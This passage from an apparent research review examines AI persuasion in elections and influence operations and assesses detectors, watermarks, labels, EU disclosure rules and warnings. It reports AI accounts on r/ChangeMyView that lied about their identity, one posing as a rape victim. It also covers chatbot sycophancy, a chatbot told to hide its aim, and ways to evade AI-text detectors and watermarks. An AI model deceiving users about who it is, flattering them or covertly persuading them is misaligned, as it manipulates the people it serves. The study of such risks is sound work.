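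Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for effects in the American midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that and lost heavily. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas a late swing caused by the AI advertisements should have favoured the Republicans. This is weak evidence about conversations with AI, because the spending was on advertisements. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without it, and a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed when the polls were off by four points.

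Tadepalli's better argument is that participants in the experiments volunteer their attention, read long paragraphs and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep has to persuade people to listen. Linch (2026) reaches a similar view more tentatively in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch gives more weight to an overall impression of real-world effects than to the experiments, and places AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined to include building relationships and capturing attention, somewhere between that of an average person and that of an average professional.

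Linch also describes a case that points the other way. Researchers from Zurich covertly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. They also lied about who they were, and one posed as a victim of rape. This happened outside a laboratory, but everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. The case fits the view that AI persuades very well when people are willing to listen, and it shows that some people are willing without being paid by a researcher.

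### Voters who ask for advice

The biggest exception to the bottleneck is people who start the conversation themselves. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. It said it should not tell him how to vote, but it compared candidates against criteria he chose. Other voters said they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage. McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that millions of Americans were turning to AI for election information, and that chatbots got voting facts wrong and recommended candidates.

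Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 per cent asked for a voting recommendation. Velez and colleagues take these figures as a sign that there is little opportunity for persuasion.

A small share of conversations can still involve many people. If a typical user has ten conversations a week, 0.01 per cent of conversations means that about one user in a thousand asked for a voting recommendation that week, and 0.51 per cent means that up to one in twenty discussed the election. About half of American adults, roughly 130 million people, use chatbots. If they all behaved like Claude's users, about 130,000 of them would have asked a chatbot how to vote that week, five weeks before the election. That is enough people for the answers to matter,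 though the estimate is very rough because 0.01 per cent of the sample is only about 25 conversations and ten conversations a week is a guess.

Velez and his co-authors add that people who bring up politics are likely to be politically engaged, and that engaged people are hard to persuade. This is plausible for a Senate race but less convincing for a county office, where even an engaged voter may know neither candidate and have nothing else to read about them.

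The field experiment also tested only arguments against people's existing views. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR about the risk that a chatbot may instead select points that reinforce the way a voter already leans, so that the voter becomes more confident without learning much. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user sycophancy. Johnson had noticed this tendency and called ChatGPT "a people pleaser". Sycophancy can occur without a hidden instruction or a company with a political aim, and an experiment that measures movement away from a person's starting view would not detect it.

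### Campaigns that text voters

Campaigns can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns used chatbots to text voters before the midterms. A campaign gives the chatbot approved material and instructions on how to engage people. The chatbot can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and, in some cases, try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate for Congress in West Virginia, used one despite describing himself as "personally pretty against AI".

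Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 per cent of the voters it texted responded, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 100,000 voters, that makes 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. A low response rate does not by itself make texting a poor method, though Tadepalli takes it as a sign of weakness. Advertising also reaches a great many people to persuade very few. If every reply led to a conversation with the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the texts would persuade 85 people, compared with 50 per 100,000 views under their cautious assumption for advertisements. The estimate of 85 is high, because some of the replies will have been a single word.

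A small number of persuaded voters may also be enough to decide a close election. Suppose a million people vote in an election, a fifth of them use the same chatbot, and it moves 1 in 100 of those users from one candidate to the other. Those 2,000 people would change the margin by 4,000 votes. Most elections are not that close, and nobody has shown that a chatbot can move 1 in 100 users on a choice between candidates without their asking. Velez and colleagues nevertheless concede the general point about close elections.

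### Influence campaigns and borrowed audiences

Governments that run covert propaganda also struggle to find an audience. When OpenAI first reported on such operations in 2024, its investigator Ben Nimmo told KQED that AI could generate content but did not solve the problem of distributing it. None of the five operations in that report scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, according to Tadepalli, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts.

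OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation in Latin America and an Iranian one that mostly concerned the war between the United States and Iran. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven invented journalists. One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which drew few likes, views or replies.

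The Russian operation got further. Its operatives posed as an education authority in Peru and, by their own account, tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish report on one such event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest barring people who professed support for Bandera from entry. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), this appeared to OpenAI to be the widest-reaching influence operation it had come across.

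AI contributed little in that case. The operatives used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in some of those reports they took credit for events that the operation had not caused. The Iranian operation relied on AI more. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which such an operation would have struggled to do a few years earlier. Both campaigns reached people through audiences that others had built. Counts of articles or followers measure reach at most, so it is unknown how many readers changed their minds.

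### Whom to protect, and in which situations

In the field experiment, a protection that halved the effect of persuasion would have reduced it by 0.017 standard deviations per person in the covert group and 0.18 in the open conversation group. Protecting someone who is about to have a long conversation on the disputed subject is therefore worth about ten times as much as protecting someone who might come across a stray remark. A warning to the whole public can still be worthwhile if it costs almost nothing per person, but the danger of covert remarks about UBI probably doesn't justify a two-hour course.

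Voters who ask a chatbot for advice should come first, especially on minor races and ballot measures, where they have no settled view and few other sources. The useful time to reach them is when they ask, and only the company that runs the chatbot is certain to be present then. A school or library that teaches them months earlier has to hope they remember. Voters who answer a campaign's text are easier to identify, because the campaign knows exactly whom it is talking to. It also knows what it has told the chatbot to argue for, and it could tell voters both things in the first message.

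Training to counter influence campaigns should focus on editors at small outlets and staff at schools and research centres. One editor who checks whether a freelance writer exists can keep a series of articles from reaching thousands of readers, who then don't need to recognise the campaign themselves.

Political conversations are rare, but chatbots may have more opportunities to persuade people on other subjects. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3 per cent of conversations and everyday money and work topics in 4.5 per cent. A company would have far more chances to sell its users a loan or an insurance policy than to change their votes, and users would often create those chances themselves by asking what to do. Protections designed only around elections will not cover the conversations in which people most often ask for advice they intend to follow.

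## Detecting AI persuasion and labelling AI text

Detection software and labels require less effort from people than warnings and lessons do, so they can in principle protect someone who has never thought about how chatbots persuade. But most of them show only that a machine wrote a text, not whether its argument is fair or slanted.

### Estimating whether a machine wrote a text

The most common detectors are classifiers, programs trained on texts by people and texts by language models to tell the two apart by their patterns of wording. Other detectors use a language model to measure how predictable each word in a text is, because models tend to produce more predictable words than people do. Both kinds produce a score, and the user decides how high it must be before a text counts as AI-written.

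Lowering a detector's threshold catches more AI text but also leads to more false accusations. People who write in set phrases or in a second language are most at risk, because their wording, like a model's, is predictable. A campaigner can easily avoid detection by asking the model for a different style, rewriting some sentences by hand or having a second model paraphrase the text. A two-line comment contains few patterns to measure, and a detector trained on last year's models may do worse on this year's. An error rate therefore applies only to the models, kind of text and text length on which the detector was tested.

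Readers also do badly at recognising AI text without the help of software. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025), some participants received an AI-written message with no information about its author. Only 31 per cent thought an AI had written it, 39 per cent thought a person had, and the rest were unsure.

### Watermarks

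A watermark makes AI text easier to detect by putting a hidden statistical pattern into the text as the model generates it. At each step the model has several plausible next words (strictly, fragments of words). In one common design, the software uses a secret key and the preceding words to pick a random half of the vocabulary, then makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that half. The favoured half changes at every step, so readers don't notice the pattern. Anyone with the key can work out each favoured half and count how often the text used it.

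Suppose a watermarked model chooses favoured words 65 per cent of the time, while ordinary text contains them 50 per cent of the time. A 200-word message from the model will then have about 130 favoured words instead of 100. The standard deviation of the count in ordinary text is √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7, so 130 is more than four standard deviations above average. Fewer than one in 50,000 ordinary messages of that length would have so many. A 20-word comment from the model will have about 13 favoured words instead of 10. A detector that flagged every comment with 13 or more would wrongly accuse the writers of about 13 per cent of ordinary comments.

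Rewriting weakens the pattern. If someone replaces half the words in the 200-word message, the expected count of favoured words falls to about 115, which ordinary text reaches about once in 50 times. The actual loss is larger, because each new word also changes which half is favoured in the steps that follow. Factual writing also leaves less room for a watermark, because the model can't replace a minister's name or a budget figure with a favoured word without making an error. Since persuasive chatbots rely heavily on factual claims, their messages may carry a weaker watermark than a story of the same length would.

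The bigger weakness is that whoever runs the model has to switch the watermark on. A campaigner with an open model can leave it out, so the absence of a watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text. Watermarks are more useful for tracing text from the models of companies that cooperate, such as a batch of comments written with a commercial chatbot.

### Looking for manipulation

A classifier that detected manipulation itself would be more directly useful. In 2024, Wilczyński and colleagues proposed one called "Manipulation Fuse", in which a language model checks another model's replies and the software blocks the misleading ones or adds a warning. They tested it on 140 quiz hints, 72 of which human annotators had judged false or misleading. When the checking model was also given the prompt behind each hint, GPT-4 flagged all of the misleading hints and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model,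 flagged 93 per cent, but about a third of the hints they flagged were not misleading.

Both models are long out of date, so these figures are a poor guide to what a current model could do. They also overstate how well the method would work in practice, because many of the prompts openly asked for a false hint and the checking model could see the prompt as well as the reply. A user, or a browser add-on working for the user, sees only the reply. The company that runs a chatbot can see its system prompt, but that company may have written the instruction to persuade.

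False alarms would be a serious problem in everyday use. On hints written to be truthful, each of the two models made 2 mistakes in 40 judgements, or 5 per cent. Suppose that 1 in 100 of a chatbot's replies is misleading and that a classifier with this false alarm rate catches every one. It would flag about 60 of every 1,000 replies, but only 10 of those would be misleading. Users who get five false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore the warnings.

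Overt manipulation leaves traces in the wording. The misleading hints were more emotional and less analytical than the truthful ones, and only the misleading ones contained self-references and expressions of certainty. Polite political argument full of statistics gives a classifier far fewer cues. A fact-checking program would pass a selection of true facts that all favour one side. Detecting the slant would require knowing what the model left out and how much space a fair answer would have given it, and reasonable people disagree about that.

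Persuasion spread over many conversations is even harder to flag. In the eight-week field experiment, the covert assistant mentioned basic income only occasionally, in a sentence or two. Any one of those remarks could have been an honest attempt to help someone worried about work. Because the assistant argued against whatever each person already believed, its remarks might have looked balanced to someone who pooled everybody's chats. An auditor would have a better chance of detecting it by posing as users with opposite views, asking the same questions and comparing the answers.

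### Limits that developers set

Developers can restrict persuasion by their own models, and two of the largest have taken different approaches. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks. It said it would handle the problem through usage rules, including a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own equivalent, the Frontier Safety Framework. The addition covers models that could change beliefs and behaviour systematically enough to cause severe harm, so a chatbot that talks people into an overpriced loan would fall far below the threshold. Usage rules cover more ordinary cases, but only on the company's own services and only if it notices the abuse. Developers can also train models to refuse. When Wilczyński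 and colleagues asked five models for misleading hints, the models produced convincing ones in 44 of 120 attempts, and some of the other attempts failed because the model mistakenly gave away the right answer.

### Whether an AI label weakens an argument

If detection works, or if the writer is honest, a platform can attach an identity label, a notice that a text or a conversation partner is AI. Gallegos and colleagues directly tested the effect of such labels in July 2024. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They chose issues on which few people have firm views, to give a label the best chance of making a difference. Three groups read the same messages, but one was told that an expert AI model had written them, another that a human policy expert had, and the third was told nothing about the author.

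Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average, whatever people had read about the author. Those who saw the AI label moved 0.11 points more than those who saw no label, with a 95 per cent interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The data therefore leave room for a label that prevents about 1.7 points of persuasion, but hardly for one that prevents more. The label made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or to whether they would share it. Inattention cannot explain this, because 94.6 per cent of the people who saw the AI label believed it. (The 9.74 points are a raw before-and-after change and may include some drift.)

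The label's wording may have helped the AI messages persuade, because "expert AI model" lends them some authority that a plain "AI-generated" would not. Gallegos and colleagues also suggest that logical, fact-based writing is credible whoever wrote it, and that a label might weaken AI messages more if they imitated a more personal style. Older participants moved 3.1 points less under the AI label than under the human one, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons, and the relevant comparison for a labelling law is with no label.

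In a conversation people have more time to think about whom they are talking to. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or another unsupported belief they held. GPT-4o then argued against it for two rounds. Some participants thought they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told the others that their partner was an "expert". Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the drop did not differ significantly between the two groups. Instructing the model to sound more human made no difference either.

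The word "expert" left some doubt about whether the partner was human. In the "expert" group, 45 per cent clearly described a human in their comments, 21 per cent suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. Boissin cautioned in an interview that the source might still matter in other settings (Dolan, 2025, *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*).

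A newer experiment on COVID-19 may have found that people are less persuaded when they know they are talking to an AI. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used much the same method, but some participants were told that their partner was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Compared with a control group, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 7.88 points when people knew they were talking to an AI and by 13.76 points when they thought it was a human. Participants also rated the AI as less neutral than the supposed human.

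The gap of 5.9 points is probably an overestimate. Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 people, roughly a third of that group, who doubted that their partner was human. They resembled the others in age, education and starting belief, but people who suspect their partner may also be harder to persuade. The gap would shrink to about 4 points if the 87 had moved only as far as the people who knew about the AI, and to about 1.4 if they had moved no further than the control group.

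Ballot and colleagues suggest that people care more about the source when their health is at stake, and that the public has become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Both explanations are plausible, but neither study tested them. The best evidence indicates that labelling a written, fact-based argument as AI-generated has almost no effect on its persuasiveness. A label may make a conversation less persuasive to someone who would otherwise believe they were talking to a person. That would have been undesirable in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, because the chatbot was correcting false beliefs.

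### Chat windows and feeds

Someone who opens ChatGPT already knows that it is an AI, so there is little reason to expect a notice saying so to change how much the conversation persuades them. They don't know what the operator has instructed the chatbot to do, and the notice doesn't include that information.

Readers of a social media feed often can't tell who wrote a comment, and sometimes its persuasiveness depends on who did. When one of the AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView posed as a rape victim, a label would have discredited the story, because such a story is evidence only if it happened to the person telling it. Similarly, fifty comments against the city's driving charge look like the views of fifty annoyed residents, but if they were labelled as AI, they would be no evidence of what residents think. By contrast, a claim that a similar charge reduced traffic in another city is equally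 true or false whoever posts it. Gallegos et al. and Boissin et al. tested arguments of this last kind, so their results don't rule out a benefit from labelling invented witnesses and crowds.

People who use AI to invent witnesses are unlikely to follow a rule that requires them to label AI text. Once readers get used to seeing labels, they may also assume that a person wrote any unlabelled comment, which would help anyone who breaks the rule.

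Honest campaigns also have a reason to avoid labels. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to evaluate a description of campaign outreach by either a human or a chatbot. People found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and it lowered their trust in the organisation behind it. It did not consistently make them less willing to take part. Nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, so the results concern a campaign's reputation, not how well labelled AI persuades.

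### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

Identity labels have been a legal duty in the European Union since 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the AI Act began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The AI Omnibus, a law passed in the summer of 2026, postponed the Act's rules on high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of Article 50's duties, as the law firm Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Companies with systems already on the market had a grace period to start marking their output, which ended on 2 December 2026.

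A company that provides a chatbot must make sure people know from the start of the first interaction that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It must also mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and offer a way to check for the mark. Organisations that use AI professionally must put a visible label on deepfakes and on AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

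Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), one prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, health advice and AI companions. Neither a line in the terms and conditions nor calling the chatbot an "assistant" counts as notice. The Commission recognises that people stop noticing banners they see too often.

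| Situation | What the person must be told | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with an instruction to argue for one side | That it is an AI | The instruction |
| AI agent that deals with people on someone's behalf | That it is an AI, and whom it acts for | What it is trying to achieve |
| News summary that a chatbot writes for one user | That the chatbot is an AI | Which facts it left out |
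| AI article on politics, published without human review | That the text is AI-generated | Who commissioned it |
| The same article after an editor checks it and takes responsibility | Nothing about AI | That AI wrote it |
| Word suggestions from an auto-completion tool | Nothing about AI | Any slant in the suggestions |

The covert assistant in the field experiment could probably have met these duties with a one-line notice at the top of the window. Article 5 of the same Act bans AI that uses deceptive or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour. But the ban applies only where this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, and an occasional remark about basic income is unlikely to meet that threshold.

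The exception for edited text is sensible for newspapers, and the European Commission requires a real check of the facts, not just spelling corrections. But if a careless editor takes responsibility for an AI-written article, readers may never learn that AI wrote it. The Iranian operation reached much of its audience this way. Private individuals who post AI text for personal reasons don't have to label it. Neither do platforms that only pass on other people's content, although the Commission encourages them to preserve the hidden marks.

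Those marks must survive common alterations and deliberate attacks as far as is technically feasible. Very short outputs, source code, translations and grammar corrections are exempt, but summaries and substantial rewrites are not. To help companies comply, the Commission published a final, voluntary code of practice on 10 June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). The code generally asks AI providers to combine several layers of marking, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes, so that one may survive if another fails. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories* (2026). Even when a text is marked, someone has to suspect it and run it through a checking tool, unless a platform does this and displays the result.

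### Political advertising

Regulation 2024/900, the EU's law on political advertising, deals more directly with who is behind a message. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025 and covers advertisements whether a person or a machine wrote them. A political advertisement must carry a label showing that it is one, who sponsored it, which election or referendum it concerns, if any, and whether the sponsor targeted particular groups. A fuller notice must give further details, including the amount spent.

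A reader who knows that a party paid for a message can guess its purpose, which the label "AI-generated" doesn't show. The regulation defines political advertising broadly enough that it could cover a chatbot a party runs to win votes, and a notice naming the party would then come close to an intent disclosure. Meta and Google ended political advertising on their EU services in response, before the law took full effect, so many voters at first got fewer advertisements rather than better-labelled ones. The regulation offers little to a voter who asks a general-purpose chatbot which candidate to choose and gets a slanted answer that nobody paid for. Under Article 50, that voter would learn only that the answer came from an AI.

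## Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them

A warning can tell people that someone may have instructed the chatbot to take a side, which an AI label leaves out. Psychologists call this a forewarning and have tested forewarnings about human persuaders since the early 1960s.

### Forewarning before chatbots

*Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled this research in two meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. One covered 17 comparisons between people who were warned before receiving a message they disagreed with and people who received the message without a warning. On average, warned people moved 0.42 standard deviations less towards the message's position (95 per cent interval 0.22 to 0.63). The warnings didn't cancel the messages' effect entirely. In seven comparisons with people who had received neither warning nor message, warned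 people still ended up about 0.2 standard deviations closer to the message's position, though this average is imprecise.

Psychologists have two main explanations for the resistance. According to reactance theory, people resist because they feel that someone is threatening their freedom to make up their own minds. The other explanation is that a warning prompts people to think of objections to the coming message and reasons for the view they already hold. If reactance were responsible, warnings that mention an intent to persuade should work best, since the intent is what threatens people's freedom. But warnings that mentioned only the intent reduced persuasion by 0.45 standard deviations, slightly more than the 0.42 for warnings that gave only the topic and the position.

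The idea that warned people argue back has better support. In 1977 Richard Petty and John Cacioppo told people what position a coming appeal would take and had them write down their thoughts before receiving it. By Wood and Quinn's calculation, these people ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from that position than people who had received neither the warning nor the appeal. In three other studies, people did an unrelated task between the warning and the message, and the warning had no detectable effect. Warnings seem to work only when people take a moment to think about them, which is a reason to doubt that notices will help if people click them away to get on with something else.

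Warnings also worked far better on subjects that affected people directly. Six experiments varied how much the subject affected participants, most by telling students that a new university policy would start either soon or years later. A warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the stakes were high and by 0.01 when they were low. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, warnings will do least for people who ask about a county office or a ballot measure they have never thought about, and these people also have the fewest defences of their own.

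In the other meta-analysis, researchers measured opinions after the warning but before the message. People had already moved 0.43 standard deviations towards the position they were about to hear, and they moved most when they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn explain this as a way for people to avoid the embarrassment of being talked into something. The shift disappeared when researchers cancelled the message, so it does little lasting harm. Still, Wood and Quinn recommend keeping people focused on the subject rather than on how gullible they might look. A warning that dwells on how persuasive AI is would draw attention to their gullibility instead.

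Newer results are less encouraging. In *Combatting the persuasive effects of misinformation*, Van Huijstee, Vermeulen and colleagues (2026) compared forewarnings with later corrections in two experiments with 657 and 427 people. The forewarnings did not significantly reduce the effect of misinformation on attitudes and intentions, and the corrections worked better. But a correction has to address what the person read, which is feasible for a false news story that thousands of people saw but much harder for a private conversation containing dozens of claims.

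### How much a general warning prevents

The general warning that Orchinik and Rand tested told people that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. It also said that models make honest mistakes but can have other motives, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that models may present information selectively, emphasising one side.

In the first of two experiments, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four opinion questions with a choice between two charities for a $100 donation. People who were warned shifted their views 1.81 points less on a 100-point scale than people who were not (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.89). In the second experiment, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with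 Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, but the interval ran from a reduction of 6.51 points to an increase of 0.04.

The p-value for that second result was 0.053, just above the conventional threshold of 0.05. If the warning did nothing, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about one time in twenty. The estimate is in the same direction as the one from the housing experiment and is larger, so the result isn't a sign that the warning failed. But the second experiment would not establish on its own that a general warning works.

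Orchinik and Rand's headline result, which combines both experiments, is that a warning reduced persuasion by 48.1 per cent. They also pooled the same data in points, which gave a reduction of 2.06 points. Unwarned people shifted by 8.42 points on average, so this is a reduction of only 24 per cent. The same two experiments therefore seem to support two different estimates of how much persuasion a warning prevents, about half and about a quarter.

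The estimate that the warning prevented a quarter of the persuasion is probably too low. It comes from dividing 2.06 by 8.42, and these two averages weight the experiments differently. The pooled warning effect of 2.06 points is close to the housing experiment's 1.81 because that experiment measured the effect about three times as precisely as the other one did. The pooled shift of 8.42 points appears to be closer to an even average of two very different shifts. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34, which is far too wide for samples of this size unless one chatbot was much more persuasive than the other. Shifts of about 4 points in the housing experiment and 12 in the other would produce an interval like that. If those were the true figures, the warning prevented 45 per cent of the persuasion in the housing experiment and 27 per cent in the other, both more than the estimate.

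The estimate that a warning removes half of the persuasion is probably too high. Orchinik and Rand calculated a separate percentage for each of the 15 topics in the second experiment and gave more weight to the more precise percentages. Each topic had only about 27 people per group, and averages from so few people vary a lot by chance. If the unwarned people on one topic happen to shift a great deal, the warning's percentage reduction looks larger. It also looks more precise, because the margin of error is divided by a bigger number, so that topic counts for more in the pooled result. Relative to its size, the pooled percentage is much more precise than the pooled reduction in points, although both come from the same conversations. This could be because a warning removes a fixed share of any persuasion, in which case percentages are the right thing to average, or it could be a product of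 the weighting.

Both percentages are harder to interpret because part of the shift among unwarned people was drift towards the middle of the scale. The result is therefore clearer in points. The four-sentence warning prevented about 2 points of persuasion, which was probably between a quarter and a half of what the chatbots achieved. Orchinik and Rand add that their team has run no other experiments on such warnings against political persuasion, so the average does not leave out any failures of theirs.

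The warning did not significantly reduce people's trust in generative AI. The estimated fall was 0.83 points on a 100-point scale, and the data are consistent with a fall of up to 2.35 points. This is reassuring for anyone who worries that warnings will put people off AI altogether. But the experiments did not test whether warned people rejected sound arguments from the chatbot they were using, which they could do while still trusting AI in general.

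### An AI label against a disclosure of intent

A notice can be much more specific than this if its writer knows the chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared this kind of notice, an intent disclosure, with a plain identity label. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked to a chatbot running on GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 policies. The researchers chose policies on which AI had been persuasive in the *Science* study and gave the chatbot that study's instruction to argue with facts and evidence. All participants knew that the conversation was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy.

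One group saw no notice. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge before the conversation and a banner with the same message throughout it. The third saw the same card with added text explaining that the chatbot had been instructed to change their opinion, which position it would argue for, and that it had been instructed not to admit this. The card also quoted the instructions and listed the kinds of evidence the chatbot would use, and the banner repeated that the chatbot was trying to change their opinion. The chatbot had no information about which group it was talking to.

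Views shifted by 12.6 points among people who saw no notice, 13.1 among those who saw the label, and 6.3 among those who saw the intent disclosure. After adjustment for starting views, the label made a difference of 0.06 points, and the data rule out an effect of much more than 2 points in either direction. The intent disclosure reduced persuasion by 6.8 points compared with no notice (95 per cent interval 4.4 to 9.2).

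The label failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI chatbot. When asked afterwards, 98 to 99 per cent of participants in every group said so, including the group without a label. Almost 30 per cent of that group mistakenly remembered seeing one. People did not overlook the real label either, since 97.8 per cent of those who were shown it recalled it correctly.

The intent disclosure made people argue back, as the older research would predict. On a seven-point scale, they agreed about half a point more strongly than the label group with statements such as "I argued against my conversation partner's points in my head". In their messages to the chatbot, 15.5 per cent of the intent disclosure group wrote something like "I disagree" or "not convinced" at least once, compared with 7.1 per cent of those who saw no notice and 7.5 per cent of those who saw the label. The messages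 are better evidence than the questionnaire, because people wrote them before giving their final opinion and answered the questionnaire afterwards. Anger did not rise significantly, which is another reason to doubt that reactance explains the resistance.

The percentage is easier to interpret here than in Orchinik and Rand's experiments because drift towards the middle should mostly cancel out. The chatbot argued for its assigned policy whatever the person thought at the start, and starting views averaged close to 50. The older finding that warnings fail on subjects of little personal importance did not hold. Participants rated their issue's importance at only about 43 out of 100 on average, but the disclosure halved the shift in their views.

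Some of the reduction could reflect people's reluctance to admit that a chatbot changed their minds when they had just been warned it would try. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured only stated opinions, not donations or other choices that would settle this. But written disagreement doubled, which suggests that at least part of the resistance was genuine.

The effect of a disclosure outside the experiment is harder to predict. The card stayed on the screen for at least ten seconds, but only 79 per cent of the people who saw the intent disclosure recalled it correctly. If the disclosure had no effect on people who failed to recall it, it reduced persuasion by 8.6 points among those who did recall it, or about two-thirds of the shift in the label group. Fewer people would take in a card that they could dismiss at once. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of learning the chatbot's aim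 from that of learning that it was instructed to hide that aim. Such an instruction is damning, and an honest campaign would have none to disclose, so its notice might reduce persuasion by less.

The experiment may understate how much disclosure protects people, because participants had to complete two rounds of conversation. Those who had seen the intent disclosure wrote slightly more messages than the others. Voters, however, can ignore a campaign's text. If a first message that discloses the intent to persuade leads some of them to do so, it will reduce exposure as well as the effect of each conversation.

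### Warnings that a chatbot is politically biased

Politicians and activists already warn people about chatbots, usually by accusing the chatbots of favouring the other side. President Trump has called AI "woke" and signed an executive order against "woke AI" in the federal government, while some left-wing organisers have urged people to quit ChatGPT. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested how such accusations affect conversations with a chatbot.

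The researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one belief about the economy that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. GPT-4.1 then tried over three rounds of conversation to persuade each person of the economists' view, with instructions not to make up evidence. Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read that AI systems may still be biased despite their designers' efforts, and that people should treat them as helpful tools, not final authorities. The rest read that the model's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of this last group also read about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and saw a photograph of him with a leading politician of that party.

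| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (scale of 0 to 4) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Training data favour the other party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The even-handed notice had no detectable effect, although the data are consistent with a reduction of up to about 17 per cent. Of the people who read the strongest message, which was about Altman, 22.1 per cent gave up the mistaken belief entirely, compared with 34.4 per cent of those who saw no message. The accusations worked about equally well on Democrats and Republicans, and on strong and weak supporters of each party.

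People who had read the strongest warning wrote more than the unwarned group, and a language model that compared the transcripts in pairs rated their messages as more argumentative but no more dismissive. This again fits the idea that a warning makes people argue back. But here they were arguing against a chatbot instructed to be truthful, and the warning helped them keep a belief that most economists think is wrong. It also slightly reduced people's trust in AI chatbots, by 0.10 standard deviations, and their willingness to let AI challenge their opinions again, by 0.20.

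The messages about Altman are also an example of persuasion by selection. Republicans read that he had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden and had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements and real photographs, but the two groups formed different impressions of ChatGPT's political leaning. People who write public warnings can unintentionally do the same by naming only one company or giving examples from only one party.

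### General and specific warnings

In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, a third group read the general warning followed by a sentence naming the position the chatbot was told to argue for. This specific warning reduced the shift by 3.50 points, compared with 3.23 for the general warning alone, a difference well within what chance could produce (p = 0.86). If that holds up, it is good news, because a general warning is far easier to deliver.

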